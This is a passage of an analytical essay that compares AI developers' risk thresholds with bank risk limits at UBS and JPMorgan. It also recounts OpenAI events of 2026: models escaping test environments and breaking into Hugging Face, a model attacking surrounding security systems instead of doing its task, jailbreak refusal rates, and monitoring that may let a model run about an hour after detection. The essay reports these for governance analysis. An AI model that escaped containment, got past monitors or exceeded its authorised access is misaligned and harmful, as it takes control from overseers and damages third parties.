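They also argue that an explicit limit would let a developer compare different dangers. A developer that sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately, in words, may accept ten times as much risk from one as from the other without noticing. Stating both thresholds in expected deaths or dollars would reveal the difference. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company with a finished model and a launch date to decide that whatever risk it estimates is acceptable. And a regulator that limits the risk itself need not prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon be obsolete.

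The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst events are rare. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues accept that this difficulty is the chief weakness of their proposal. They also accept that people will disagree about how much to value a life or how cautious to be. They reply that developers already make these choices whenever they release a model, but without stating them.

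One objection to a limit on estimated risk is that it rewards low estimates. A company that can no longer dispute how much risk is acceptable can dispute the estimate instead, which is harder for outsiders to check. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an attack into stages and asking different experts about each, so that no single expert controls the result. This makes collusion harder, but small errors multiply across the stages. If each of five stages has a 40% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 1% chance. If every expert is slightly optimistic and estimates 30%, the result falls to about 0.24%, less than a quarter as much.

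Because of these problems, the paper recommends that, as a compromise, developers choose a limit on risk, work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit without safeguards, and base most of their decisions on those capabilities, which are easier to test. Risk estimates should inform decisions without settling them. For example, if estimated risk exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its directors or a regulator, or run further tests.

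Risk estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, so a developer can't responsibly release a model just because an estimate falls below a threshold. The right use for an estimate seems to be making the developer say how many attackers it expects and how much its model would help them. Outsiders can dispute those figures in a way that they can't dispute the word "acceptable".

Progress since 2024 has been partial. Researchers have proposed tiers based on quantities of risk and methods adapted from nuclear power and aviation, but in April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still listed tying acceptance criteria to actual harm as an open problem. The EU code asks developers to estimate risk and compare the result with criteria set in advance, but it bases the tiers on capabilities. OpenAI says its cyber tiers incorporate risk estimates, but it has not published them. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's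 Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed shared limits in November based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is much easier to measure than risk but is only distantly related to it.

### How much the safeguards must stop

An invented example shows what an explicit limit would require. Suppose people worldwide make 20 serious attempts a year at a certain kind of biological attack. Without the new model, 0.5% of attempts succeed, or 0.1 a year, which is one a decade. If everyone making an attempt had the model without safeguards, 2% would succeed, or 0.4 a year. The model would therefore add 0.3 successful attacks a year.

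Suppose also that the developer accepts an increase of 0.001 attacks a year, or one extra attack every 1,000 years. Its safeguards must then prevent 0.299 of the 0.3 added attacks a year, or about 99.7%.

The same figures give a capability threshold. If attackers make 20 attempts, the permitted increase of 0.001 successful attacks would raise their success rate from 0.5% to 0.505%, so any model that raises it further needs safeguards. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need tens of millions of volunteers to detect a difference that small. In practice, the developer would have to require safeguards for any model that gave attackers noticeable help.

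All the inputs are guesses, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Assumption | Added attacks a year without safeguards | Added attacks that may get past |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.3 | 1 in 300 |
| 10 attempts a year | 0.15 | 1 in 150 |
| 40 attempts a year | 0.6 | 1 in 600 |
| Success rises to 5% | 0.9 | 1 in 900 |
| Accepted increase of 0.01 a year | 0.3 | 1 in 30 |

A developer that thought its estimate of the added risk might be three times too low could aim for one in 900 as a safety margin. The accepted increase matters as much as the other figures, and research on attackers cannot determine what it should be. If each attack killed 1,000 people, even the most permissive limit that Koessler and colleagues found in other industries, one in a million per year, would let only one in 300,000 of the added attacks get past. The comparison is rough, since some of those limits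 cover far narrower activities, such as transporting dangerous substances. But it suggests that accepting one extra attack in 1,000 years is not especially cautious.

Blocking 99.7% of dangerous requests does not stop 99.7% of the added attacks, because an attacker whose request fails can rephrase it. If each request has a one in 300 chance of getting through, independently of the others, someone who makes 300 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The developer therefore has to detect and cut off people who keep trying, as well as refuse their requests.

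Developers usually combine several protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safety reviews for research, internal use and public release, each held to determine whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. In the example, two safeguards that each stop 95% of the added attacks would together let through one in 400 if they fail independently, which is within the accepted increase. If the trick that defeats one always defeats the other, one in 20 gets through, and the model adds 0.015 attacks a year, 15 times the accepted increase.

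The developer also has to show that its safeguards are this effective. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 300 attacks would get through, it would need to run about 900 realistic simulated attacks and have the safeguards stop every one. Even then, real attackers might try something the testers had not thought of. OpenAI says it will set a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 rules, criticized the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how confident the company had to be, and concluded that the rules were not much of a commitment.

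If the developer can't show that its safeguards stop 99.7% of the added attacks, it can reduce the number of attackers who get the model. Suppose it sells only to laboratories it has vetted, so that one of the 20 yearly attempts involves the model. Without other safeguards, the model would then add 0.015 attacks a year, and the other safeguards would need to stop about 93% of them. If the developer later puts the same model into a product that anyone can use, the safeguards must again stop 99.7%.

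## How new products make a firm's risk limits out of date

Banks were adding new products under old risk limits long before AI developers were. A bank that adds a new product can stay within every limit and still carry much more risk than its directors agreed to, because they set the limits without that product in mind.

A bank's risk limits can become out of date in four ways. A new product may bring a kind of risk that no limit covers. Several businesses may each stay within their limits while their combined risk exceeds the bank's risk appetite. The bank may use a method that doesn't suit the product and so underestimate its risk when checking it against the limit. Or the bank's capacity to bear risk may fall while its appetite stays the same.

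### A fourth business

The bank in the earlier example has a risk capacity of £100 million, a risk appetite of £60 million and three businesses with limits of £20 million each. Suppose its trading desk has sold enough bonds to get back to its limit, so that the recession in the stress test would now cost the whole bank £51 million.

The bank then starts a fourth business, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, and the managers ask for a limit of £20 million, the same as the other three have. At first the business has lent so little that it would lose only £2 million in the recession. That brings the bank's total loss to £53 million, and senior management approves the limit because the total is comfortably below £60 million. But the four limits now add up to £80 million, and two years later every business is using all of its limit.

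| Business | Limit | Estimated loss at launch | Estimated loss two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Company loans | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Trading | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Instalment credit | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Whole bank | 60 | 53 | 80 |

Every business is within its limit, so each head of business can truthfully report no problems. Yet the recession would cost the bank £20 million more than the directors agreed to risk, and only someone who compares the total loss with that agreed amount will notice. The bank would still be above its legal minimum, but a loss 25% higher than expected would bring it down to that minimum.

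The bank can't move unused room from one business to another, because none is left. The Financial Stability Board also suggests cutting the risk in another business or increasing the bank's capacity, for instance by raising capital. The directors could keep the £60 million and give each of the four businesses £15 million. Raising capital alone wouldn't be enough, because the total would still exceed the appetite until the directors also decided to take more risk.

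Now suppose a fall in the markets costs the bank £25 million but leaves its remaining business as risky as before. Its capital drops from £520 million to £495 million. It would still need £420 million in the recession, so its capacity is now £75 million. The four businesses, all still within their limits, could lose £80 million between them, which would leave the bank £5 million short of its legal minimum.

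The fall in capacity would matter even if the bank had never started the fourth business. Three businesses that could together lose £60 million would fit within both the appetite and the new capacity, but the bank's margin for error would have shrunk from £40 million to £15 million. It could survive a loss only a quarter higher than expected, down from two-thirds. To keep its appetite at the same share of capacity, the bank would have to cut it to £45 million, or £11.25 million for each of four businesses. It would have to do so quickly, because bad markets tend to reduce a bank's capacity at about the same time as they cause the losses its limits are meant to contain.

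These calculations assume that the bank knows how much it would lose on instalment credit in a recession. Its staff might have based the estimate on records of credit card customers, who had to pass a stricter check than the shoppers did. If the true loss were £35 million, the new business would be £15 million over its limit while appearing to meet it exactly. The limits also cover only losses in a recession. If a court found that the bank had misled shoppers about its charges and ordered refunds, the bank could lose a lot of money even in a boom, and none of its four limits would have restrained that risk.

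### How UBS lost track of its mortgage bonds

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down its investments by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mainly because of American mortgages. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission told UBS to investigate itself, and UBS published a summary for its shareholders in April 2008. According to the commission's report, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), its own later inquiries confirmed the bank's account in every relevant respect, including that UBS had not known until August 2007 how much mortgage risk it was carrying, or what kind.

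About half the loss came from one product. A desk in the investment bank pooled mortgage bonds and divided the pool into slices, known as collateralized debt obligations or CDOs, which it sold to investors. If homeowners defaulted, the lowest slice took the first losses. The top slice, called Super Senior, lost money only after the slices below it were gone. It had the highest credit rating, AAA, and seemed so safe that it paid very little interest, which made it hard to sell.

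UBS kept these top slices as a long-term investment. Its excellent credit rating let it borrow cheaply, so even their low return was profitable if it held enough of them. By the start of the crisis it held $50 billion. Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* quotes the shareholder report to show that UBS had bought $20.8 billion of these slices from other firms. The desk had therefore gone from making a product for sale to investing in it on a huge scale, and was not just stuck with its own unsold stock.

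UBS measured its market risk mainly by **value at risk**, or VaR, which uses past price movements to estimate the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a news article on the shareholder report, noted that both the VaR figures and the stress tests relied on only five years of favourable data. The bank had also bought protection against losses on many of its Super Senior holdings, and its reports to senior managers left out whatever it considered fully protected. As a result, the desk could add billions of dollars of these bonds with almost no effect on the figure UBS compared with its limits.

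Much of the protection was thin. In one common type of trade, it covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of the holding's value, or $20 million to $40 million on a holding of $1 billion. UBS eventually wrote down its Super Senior holdings by $21.7 billion, about 43% of the $50 billion, which is equivalent to losing $430 million on a holding of $1 billion. According to the figures Salmon quoted, holdings with this thin protection caused 63% of the Super Senior losses up to the end of 2007.

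A simple cap on the face value of the bonds would have exposed the build-up regardless of the model's results, but most of the bank's business lines had no such cap. UBS later stopped including its American mortgage holdings in daily VaR. According to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, the bank said that VaR was not an adequate way to measure or control such hard-to-sell positions.

The AAA ratings also reduced the capital that regulators required UBS to hold against these bonds, which made the error harder to find. If the bank in the example relied on ratings that turned out to be wrong, it would underestimate its losses in a recession. It would also overestimate its capacity, because the legal minimum for capital would rise once the ratings fell. Comparing its risk with its capacity would not reveal the mistake, because both would look better than they were.

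Other parts of UBS were exposed to the same market. The unit that managed the bank's spare cash held about $30 billion of bonds backed by mortgages, car loans and other consumer debts, and thought it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price. It could not, and UBS wrote down its emergency reserve of cash and easily sold assets by $1.99 billion. An in-house investment firm, Dillon Read Capital Management, accounted for about 22% of all the write-downs. Senior managers had no concise overview of the bank's total position in risky mortgages. In August 2007, UBS had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of investments that would lose value if the American mortgage market fell, and 66.1 billion that would gain.

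This resembles the example of the fourth business, except that the directors in that example could see a correct total. UBS never measured the risk properly, so we can't tell from its records whether each business would have been within a properly measured limit.

The bank also took on a risk that its limits did not cover at all. It had bought some of its protection from specialist insurers, which were more likely to fail if the bonds they insured lost value, which was also when UBS was most likely to need them to pay. UBS judged the insurers' creditworthiness mainly by its own internal ratings and did not allow for this link.

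The losses then reduced the bank's capacity. UBS reported that its shareholders' equity fell from 51.1 billion Swiss francs in June 2007 to 16.4 billion in March 2008. Its Tier 1 ratio, which is core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, fell from 12.3% to 6.9%. Equity recovered to 44.3 billion francs by June 2008, after UBS raised new capital. The fall in capacity resulted from the earlier failures rather than causing them, but a risk appetite based on the June 2007 figures would have been badly out of date nine months later.

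From 2004 until the crisis, UBS's directors kept to a conservative risk appetite, and management repeatedly refused requests to raise limits and to lend to heavily indebted companies. UBS preferred bonds that it thought it could sell easily. At the same time, it set its investment bank ambitious targets for profit and for catching up with rivals. The strict limits on risks that managers could see may have encouraged the bank to grow in areas where its measures showed almost no risk.

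### How JPMorgan halved its reported risk

JPMorgan's staff had plenty of warning, unlike UBS's managers, whose measures gave them little. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, held the derivatives in one large portfolio. According to an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank announced on 10 May that it had lost about $2 billion since the start of April. The losses kept growing as the bank tried to reduce the portfolio's risk.

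A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the portfolio had roughly tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value. It counted more than 330 breaches of risk limits in the first four months of 2012. The office exceeded its VaR limit in January, and by the end of that month the bank had switched to a new VaR model.

GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the new model put the office's VaR at $67 million for the first quarter of 2012. Once the size of the losses was clear, JPMorgan recalculated the figure with the old model and got $129 million. The same trades would exceed any limit between those two figures under the old model, but not under the new one.

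For the first quarter of 2011, both models put the office's VaR at $60 million, so a comparison on the old portfolio would have shown no difference. The gap appeared only after the portfolio had changed. A year later, the office's VaR had risen 12% under the new model and more than doubled under the old one.

A change of model can alter how much risk a limit allows even if the dollar limit stays the same. On the first-quarter figures, the office could have held a portfolio nearly twice as large under the new model for the same reported VaR. Such a change in effect resets the limit, but a reader who sees only that the office is below an unchanged limit will miss it. A lower figure doesn't prove that the new model is wrong, since the old one might have exaggerated the risk.

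The old model would not have predicted a loss of $6 billion either. VaR estimates what a portfolio might lose over a short period in fairly ordinary markets. It is a poor guide to a holding so large that selling it moves the price, because the owner may keep losing money for months while selling it. The bank therefore needed both a better VaR model and a limit on the portfolio's size or on how long it would take to sell.

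The bank's own account puts more weight on the people involved. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) said that the investment office's judgement and execution were poor, and that its staff did a poor job of passing problems up to senior managers. It also found that scrutiny of the office had not kept pace with its activities. According to the magazine *CFO*, the final review in January 2013 added some criticism of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, saying he could have done more to check what he was told about the losses.

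### Approving a new product

Banks try to prevent such failures with a new-product approval process. Before a business launches a product, staff from areas such as risk, finance, law and technology check that the bank can value it, measure its risk and process its transactions. The Financial Stability Board expects business heads to align decisions on new and modified products with the bank's risk appetite, and the chief financial officer to take risk appetite into account in decisions about new products.

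For the instalment business, the reviewers should ask whether the product could lose money in a way that no limit covers, which might lead them to identify the risk from refunds. They should also ask how much they can learn about these shoppers from records of credit card customers. They should then add up all four limits and compare the total with the appetite, first at the current capacity and then at a lower one. After this, they might give the business a £5 million limit, taken from the unused part of the mortgage limit, and require a new review before it could grow further.

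UBS had a process of this kind, called the New Business Initiative, but did not use it for the trades that mattered most. Its staff approved CDO deals one at a time and at a fairly late stage. They handled the thinly protected trades the same way, although the Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought these were numerous enough to justify a full review. UBS was preparing such a review in mid-2007 but abandoned it as the market collapsed.

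When a bank approves deals one at a time, 50 deals of $1 billion can each look acceptable without anyone deciding whether the bank should hold $50 billion. The timing at UBS made this worse, because staff began to review the protection only after the bank had bought or kept the bonds. Refusing to approve the protection would have left UBS holding the same bonds with even less of it, so reviewers had a strong reason to approve.

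The reviewers were also under daily pressure to decide quickly and in the traders' favour. The regulator noticed that they tended to carry out checks as quickly and sparingly as possible. UBS's internal auditors had repeatedly warned of defects in how the bank handled both kinds of approval, but not of the mortgage risk itself. In its shareholder report, the bank also admitted that its risk controllers had not sufficiently challenged the CDO desk as the desk's holdings grew, according to Lanka Business Online.

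JPMorgan's losses would have been harder to prevent this way, because its derivatives portfolio was not new but had grown and changed as traders altered what was in it. An approval process that begins when somebody proposes a new product has no obvious starting point when traders buy more of what they already hold. Directors should also consider risk appetite when an existing product grows.

One solution is for an approval to lapse when the portfolio reaches a certain size. A bank that approved a portfolio of $50 billion would have to review it again before it reached, say, $75 billion. This limit is crude, since $1 billion of safe bonds uses up as much of it as $1 billion of risky ones. It may also prevent traders from buying protection that the bank needs. Its great advantage is that a mistaken risk model can't make the portfolio look smaller than it is.

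Such a cap may not have saved either bank. The regulator said only that a full review at UBS might have led to a cap, which might have limited the damage. UBS's managers had discussed limits on the size of the balance sheet since 2005 and repeatedly put them off, which the regulator considered a legitimate business judgement. The investment bank had just had a record year, and the CDO and mortgage teams were asking for higher limits in 2007, so UBS might have raised any cap it set. At JPMorgan, where staff had already seen hundreds of breaches, another limit would have helped only if somebody had enforced it.

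### How far two failures can support a general rule

Some of the argument is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the UBS or JPMorgan cases. Four limits of £20 million add up to more than £60 million, and a fixed risk appetite takes up a larger share of a bank's risk capacity when that capacity shrinks. The two cases show that banks with large risk departments can fail to notice that their limits no longer work, or can notice and fail to act.

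These two cases provide no evidence of how often this happens. Both are famous because the losses were enormous. A bank would have had little reason to publish a report if its limits went out of date without it losing money, or if it reviewed a new product well and avoided a loss. To estimate how often new products make limits out of date, researchers would need a sample of launches chosen without knowing how each turned out.

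A rough comparison with UBS's rivals shows that bad risk measures alone were not enough to produce losses on the bank's scale. Virtually all of them misjudged the same mortgage risks, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, yet UBS lost far more than most. Some competitors had begun to reduce their exposure in the third quarter of 2006. UBS also had ambitious growth targets and lent money to its own traders on generous terms, and the regulator blamed the combination of weaknesses. Out-of-date limits therefore don't explain the full $42.8 billion loss, though better limits might have reduced it considerably.

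It also matters who wrote the accounts, because a bank has an obvious interest in blaming systems that it can replace rather than executives who still work there. UBS's lawyers and internal auditors prepared its report to the regulator, with help from outside law firms and accountants. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* noted that the audit firm KPMG had checked the shareholder version, but only to see whether it was a reasonable summary of the longer report. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called that bank's final report an inside job and pointed out that its view of Dimon matched his own earlier conclusions about himself.

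UBS's and JPMorgan's accounts are most reliable where someone else confirmed them or where the bank gained nothing by the admission. The Swiss regulator supported UBS's explanation of how its mortgage bonds disappeared from its risk reports, though the regulator relied partly on the bank's own inquiry. JPMorgan had no reason to exaggerate when it restated its VaR at almost twice the original figure. Both admissions concern how the banks measured risk, so there is considerably better evidence that a measure can fail after a portfolio changes than that an approval process would have prevented the losses.

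## How new AI models and uses have outgrown developers' thresholds

UBS and JPMorgan learned that their limits no longer worked when they lost money. OpenAI learned the same about its own limits in 2026, first in an argument over a coding agent and then, much more publicly, when its models broke into another company.

OpenAI's rules at the time were the second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. When OpenAI wrote them, its tests suggested that its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm, even without safeguards. It was therefore writing mainly about future models and had to guess how capable they would be and how people would use them.

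### A coding agent and a disputed condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, in February 2026. Its safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), described the model as able to take on long-running tasks involving research and tools while a user steered it. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack.

OpenAI restricted the product accordingly. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but that OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets other companies' software call a model automatically and at scale. Security professionals had to pass vetting before using the model for riskier work. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors also sent suspicious requests to an older model less capable of attacks.

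These measures protect against people who misuse the model. The dispute was about **misalignment**, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the High rating also required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

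Both sides could point to the same table in the framework. One column lists the safeguards for a High cyber rating, which include safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company, with no further condition. The next column, which describes the harm OpenAI is worried about, is narrower. It concerns models that could get around the company's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, without human direction.

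OpenAI read the description of the harm as a condition on the safeguards, so that only a model with both abilities needs the extra protection. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. This reading fits the apparent purpose of the rule, because a model that needs constant direction is unlikely to escape its developer's controls. The critics read the list of safeguards as written, without that condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

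The critics' reading fits the rest of the framework better. OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomy there as one argument it might make that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough. That suggests the company should have made its case about autonomy in a report on those safeguards, instead of treating the lack of autonomy as a reason not to need safeguards. This may have made little practical difference, since OpenAI said its internal safety group had confirmed the judgement. But a safeguards report would also have had to state how well the protections worked and what risk remained.

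OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified its intention before releasing the model.

The table's meaning is clearer than whether the model really lacked autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy, so it relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Neither point is decisive, since a model can finish long programming tasks and still be unable to carry out an attack alone. But OpenAI has elsewhere treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Without a definitive test, OpenAI would struggle to rule out autonomy, so the same precaution would probably have led it to add the safeguards.

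In April 2025, OpenAI considered long-range autonomy too poorly understood to have a threshold and listed it as a research subject. Ten months later, OpenAI was using its judgement about this ability to decide whether a safeguard applied to a product it was selling.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which a few years ago were voluntary promises. A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The company said it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

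### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a closed internal test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company having underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was staff use of its best models and large runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for the behaviour the developer wants. The company had not monitored every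 run in which a model could use tools.

The framework did cover internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called the framework's treatment of misalignment inside the company much better than the first version's, but noted that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment. The problem was when the requirements took effect. A model had to go through the full set of tests before release. If it reached High, it needed protection against misuse before outsiders could use it, and protection against misalignment if the company used it on a large scale, but a test run did not clearly count as outside use or large-scale internal use.

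Yet testing can be one of the riskiest uses of a model. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, so staff run the model at its most dangerous before anyone has decided which safeguards it needs. An AI developer therefore has to contain an untested model in case it is over the threshold, just as a laboratory has to contain a virus while measuring how infectious it is.

The framework allowed for a review during training if OpenAI's forecasts suggested a severe risk. That helps only when the forecasts are accurate, and Pachocki said this forecast was wrong.

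OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, paying customers were using a model with stronger safeguards than the one the company's own testers were using.

Several experts thought the models had also crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted two of them, Calvin and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston. Johnston admitted that the threshold's wording left room for doubt. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". If this means a model must exploit flaws at every level, it could break into many companies and still be below the threshold. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached the threshold, and promised a technical report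 after its review.

The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence from February. The July models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seemed to have the long-range autonomy that GPT-5.3-Codex supposedly lacked, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. The incident does not prove him right about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model. But OpenAI had based its exemption on a judgement about that one model, and it needed to make that judgement again for each later model.

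The problem appears to go beyond the wording of one company's rules. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI responded by stopping its best models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could restart. It now requires stronger isolation wherever a model's own code runs, and arranges its networks so that one compromised component should not let a model reach the internet.

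Outsiders are also starting to examine what happens before models are released. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Soon afterwards, OpenAI named four outside evaluators that would get extensive access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The usual pre-release test would take place only after that run had ended.

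### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI wrote detailed safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. Its framework required staff to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, got there first.

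| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical for cyberattack. It pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules. |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it means to release. Its largest planned run is still on hold, and it announces changes to the framework. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run under new safety and security requirements. |
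| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release. |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing down one of its own models because of cyber risks. After a two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls.

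OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt did not apply in August, because it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and that by September it had specified what was needed. The first claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own precaution of treating a model as over the threshold when it cannot rule this out. The second is stronger, because Path to Astra named two dangers that safeguards had to cover, both during development and after release: people using the model for attacks, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

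OpenAI did not, however, publish a standard that an outsider could check. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in 12 still got past this layer of protection, though other layers may have caught most of those. Without a published requirement for the layers combined, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra passed or by how much.

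The evidence on misalignment has a similar weakness. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind July's Hugging Face incident to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra would not repeat that incident, but weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents.

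The new controls on training did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was still training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

OpenAI's monitoring, at least, is now much broader. The company requires it whenever a model at least as capable as Sol has access to tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever Astra is used with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and they pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detection. In the most serious cases, staff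 are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected a problem.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, meaning the work of running a model rather than updating it. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because training also uses compute to update the model. If a training run uses 1,000 units of compute for inference and 500 for updates, monitoring would add about 200 units, or 13% of the original total.

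Because OpenAI rated Sol High, the monitoring rule also creates a level of protection partway through the High tier. The 2025 framework does not mention this level, which OpenAI defined by comparison with one of its own models.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would change the framework to bring these safeguards together and reflect the environments in which models operate. Most of the document dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Constantin initially reported that the framework had belonged to a team OpenAI dissolved in July, but later wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

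OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by the end of November. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework for this. Its list of safety posts from 7 October to 9 November does not include a new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, it described its current practice for its three safety reviews. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model under a document that still had no standard for Critical safeguards.

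### One model with several sets of safeguards

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky than from ordinary users.

OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards strict enough for the general public also stop some security teams from finding flaws in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

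Astra exceeds the capability threshold however OpenAI sells it, but the residual risk varies with the safeguards and the users. The framework partly accounts for this. Reviewers assess the safeguards for each planned release, and OpenAI may argue that the people who get access can be trusted. But reviewers could correctly approve every version without ever assessing the versions together.

In the earlier example, people make 20 attempts at a biological attack each year, and the developer accepts an increase of 0.001 successful attacks a year. Suppose one of the 20 attempts involves a version for vetted customers and the other 19 involve a public version. If reviewers allow each version the full 0.001, the developer will have accepted a total of 0.002 without anyone deciding to. The developer could stay within the original figure by allowing each version half of it. The public version would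 then have to stop about 99.8% of the added attacks, and the vetted version about 97%, up from the 93% that was enough when it was the only version on sale.

A developer also has to choose which version to test. OpenAI's published benchmark results for Astra show what it can do with Daybreak Blue access, and customers with default access would get a less capable version. Testing the stronger version is right for deciding whether the model is over a threshold, because anyone who stole or borrowed an approved account could use it. Testing the default version would be more useful for judging how much its safeguards limit what users can do.

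### Models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, releasing the weights counts as a significant change in how OpenAI makes a model available, and it calls for a new review if the existing reports on the model's abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI says the tests may also need to include fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), because anyone who downloads the weights can use it to train away the model's refusals.

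Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible and concluded that even this version was below its High threshold.

That reasoning would no longer work for OpenAI's leading models, which have since passed the High and then the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI has also come to rely on protections that would not come with a downloaded model. It runs classifiers that check requests, watches accounts for signs of misuse and can stop a task partway through. Of the main safeguards OpenAI described for Astra, only the model's own training would come with the weights, and users could undo much of it.

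A developer should therefore judge downloadable weights by what the model can do with no safeguards. In the numerical example, the unprotected model adds 0.3 attacks a year, which is 300 times the accepted increase. The developer might be able to offer that model through a well-guarded service, but releasing the weights would exceed its limit.

Mistakes are also harder to correct after OpenAI releases a model's weights. If better supporting software brings out new abilities in a model on OpenAI's servers, the company can test it again and add safeguards. The company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it needs a wider safety margin before releasing weights than before launching a chatbot.

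### Limits for each model or for the whole developer

Developers mostly set thresholds for one model at a time. A company could keep every model within its threshold and still accept more total risk with each release, as the bank did when it gave its fourth business a separate limit.

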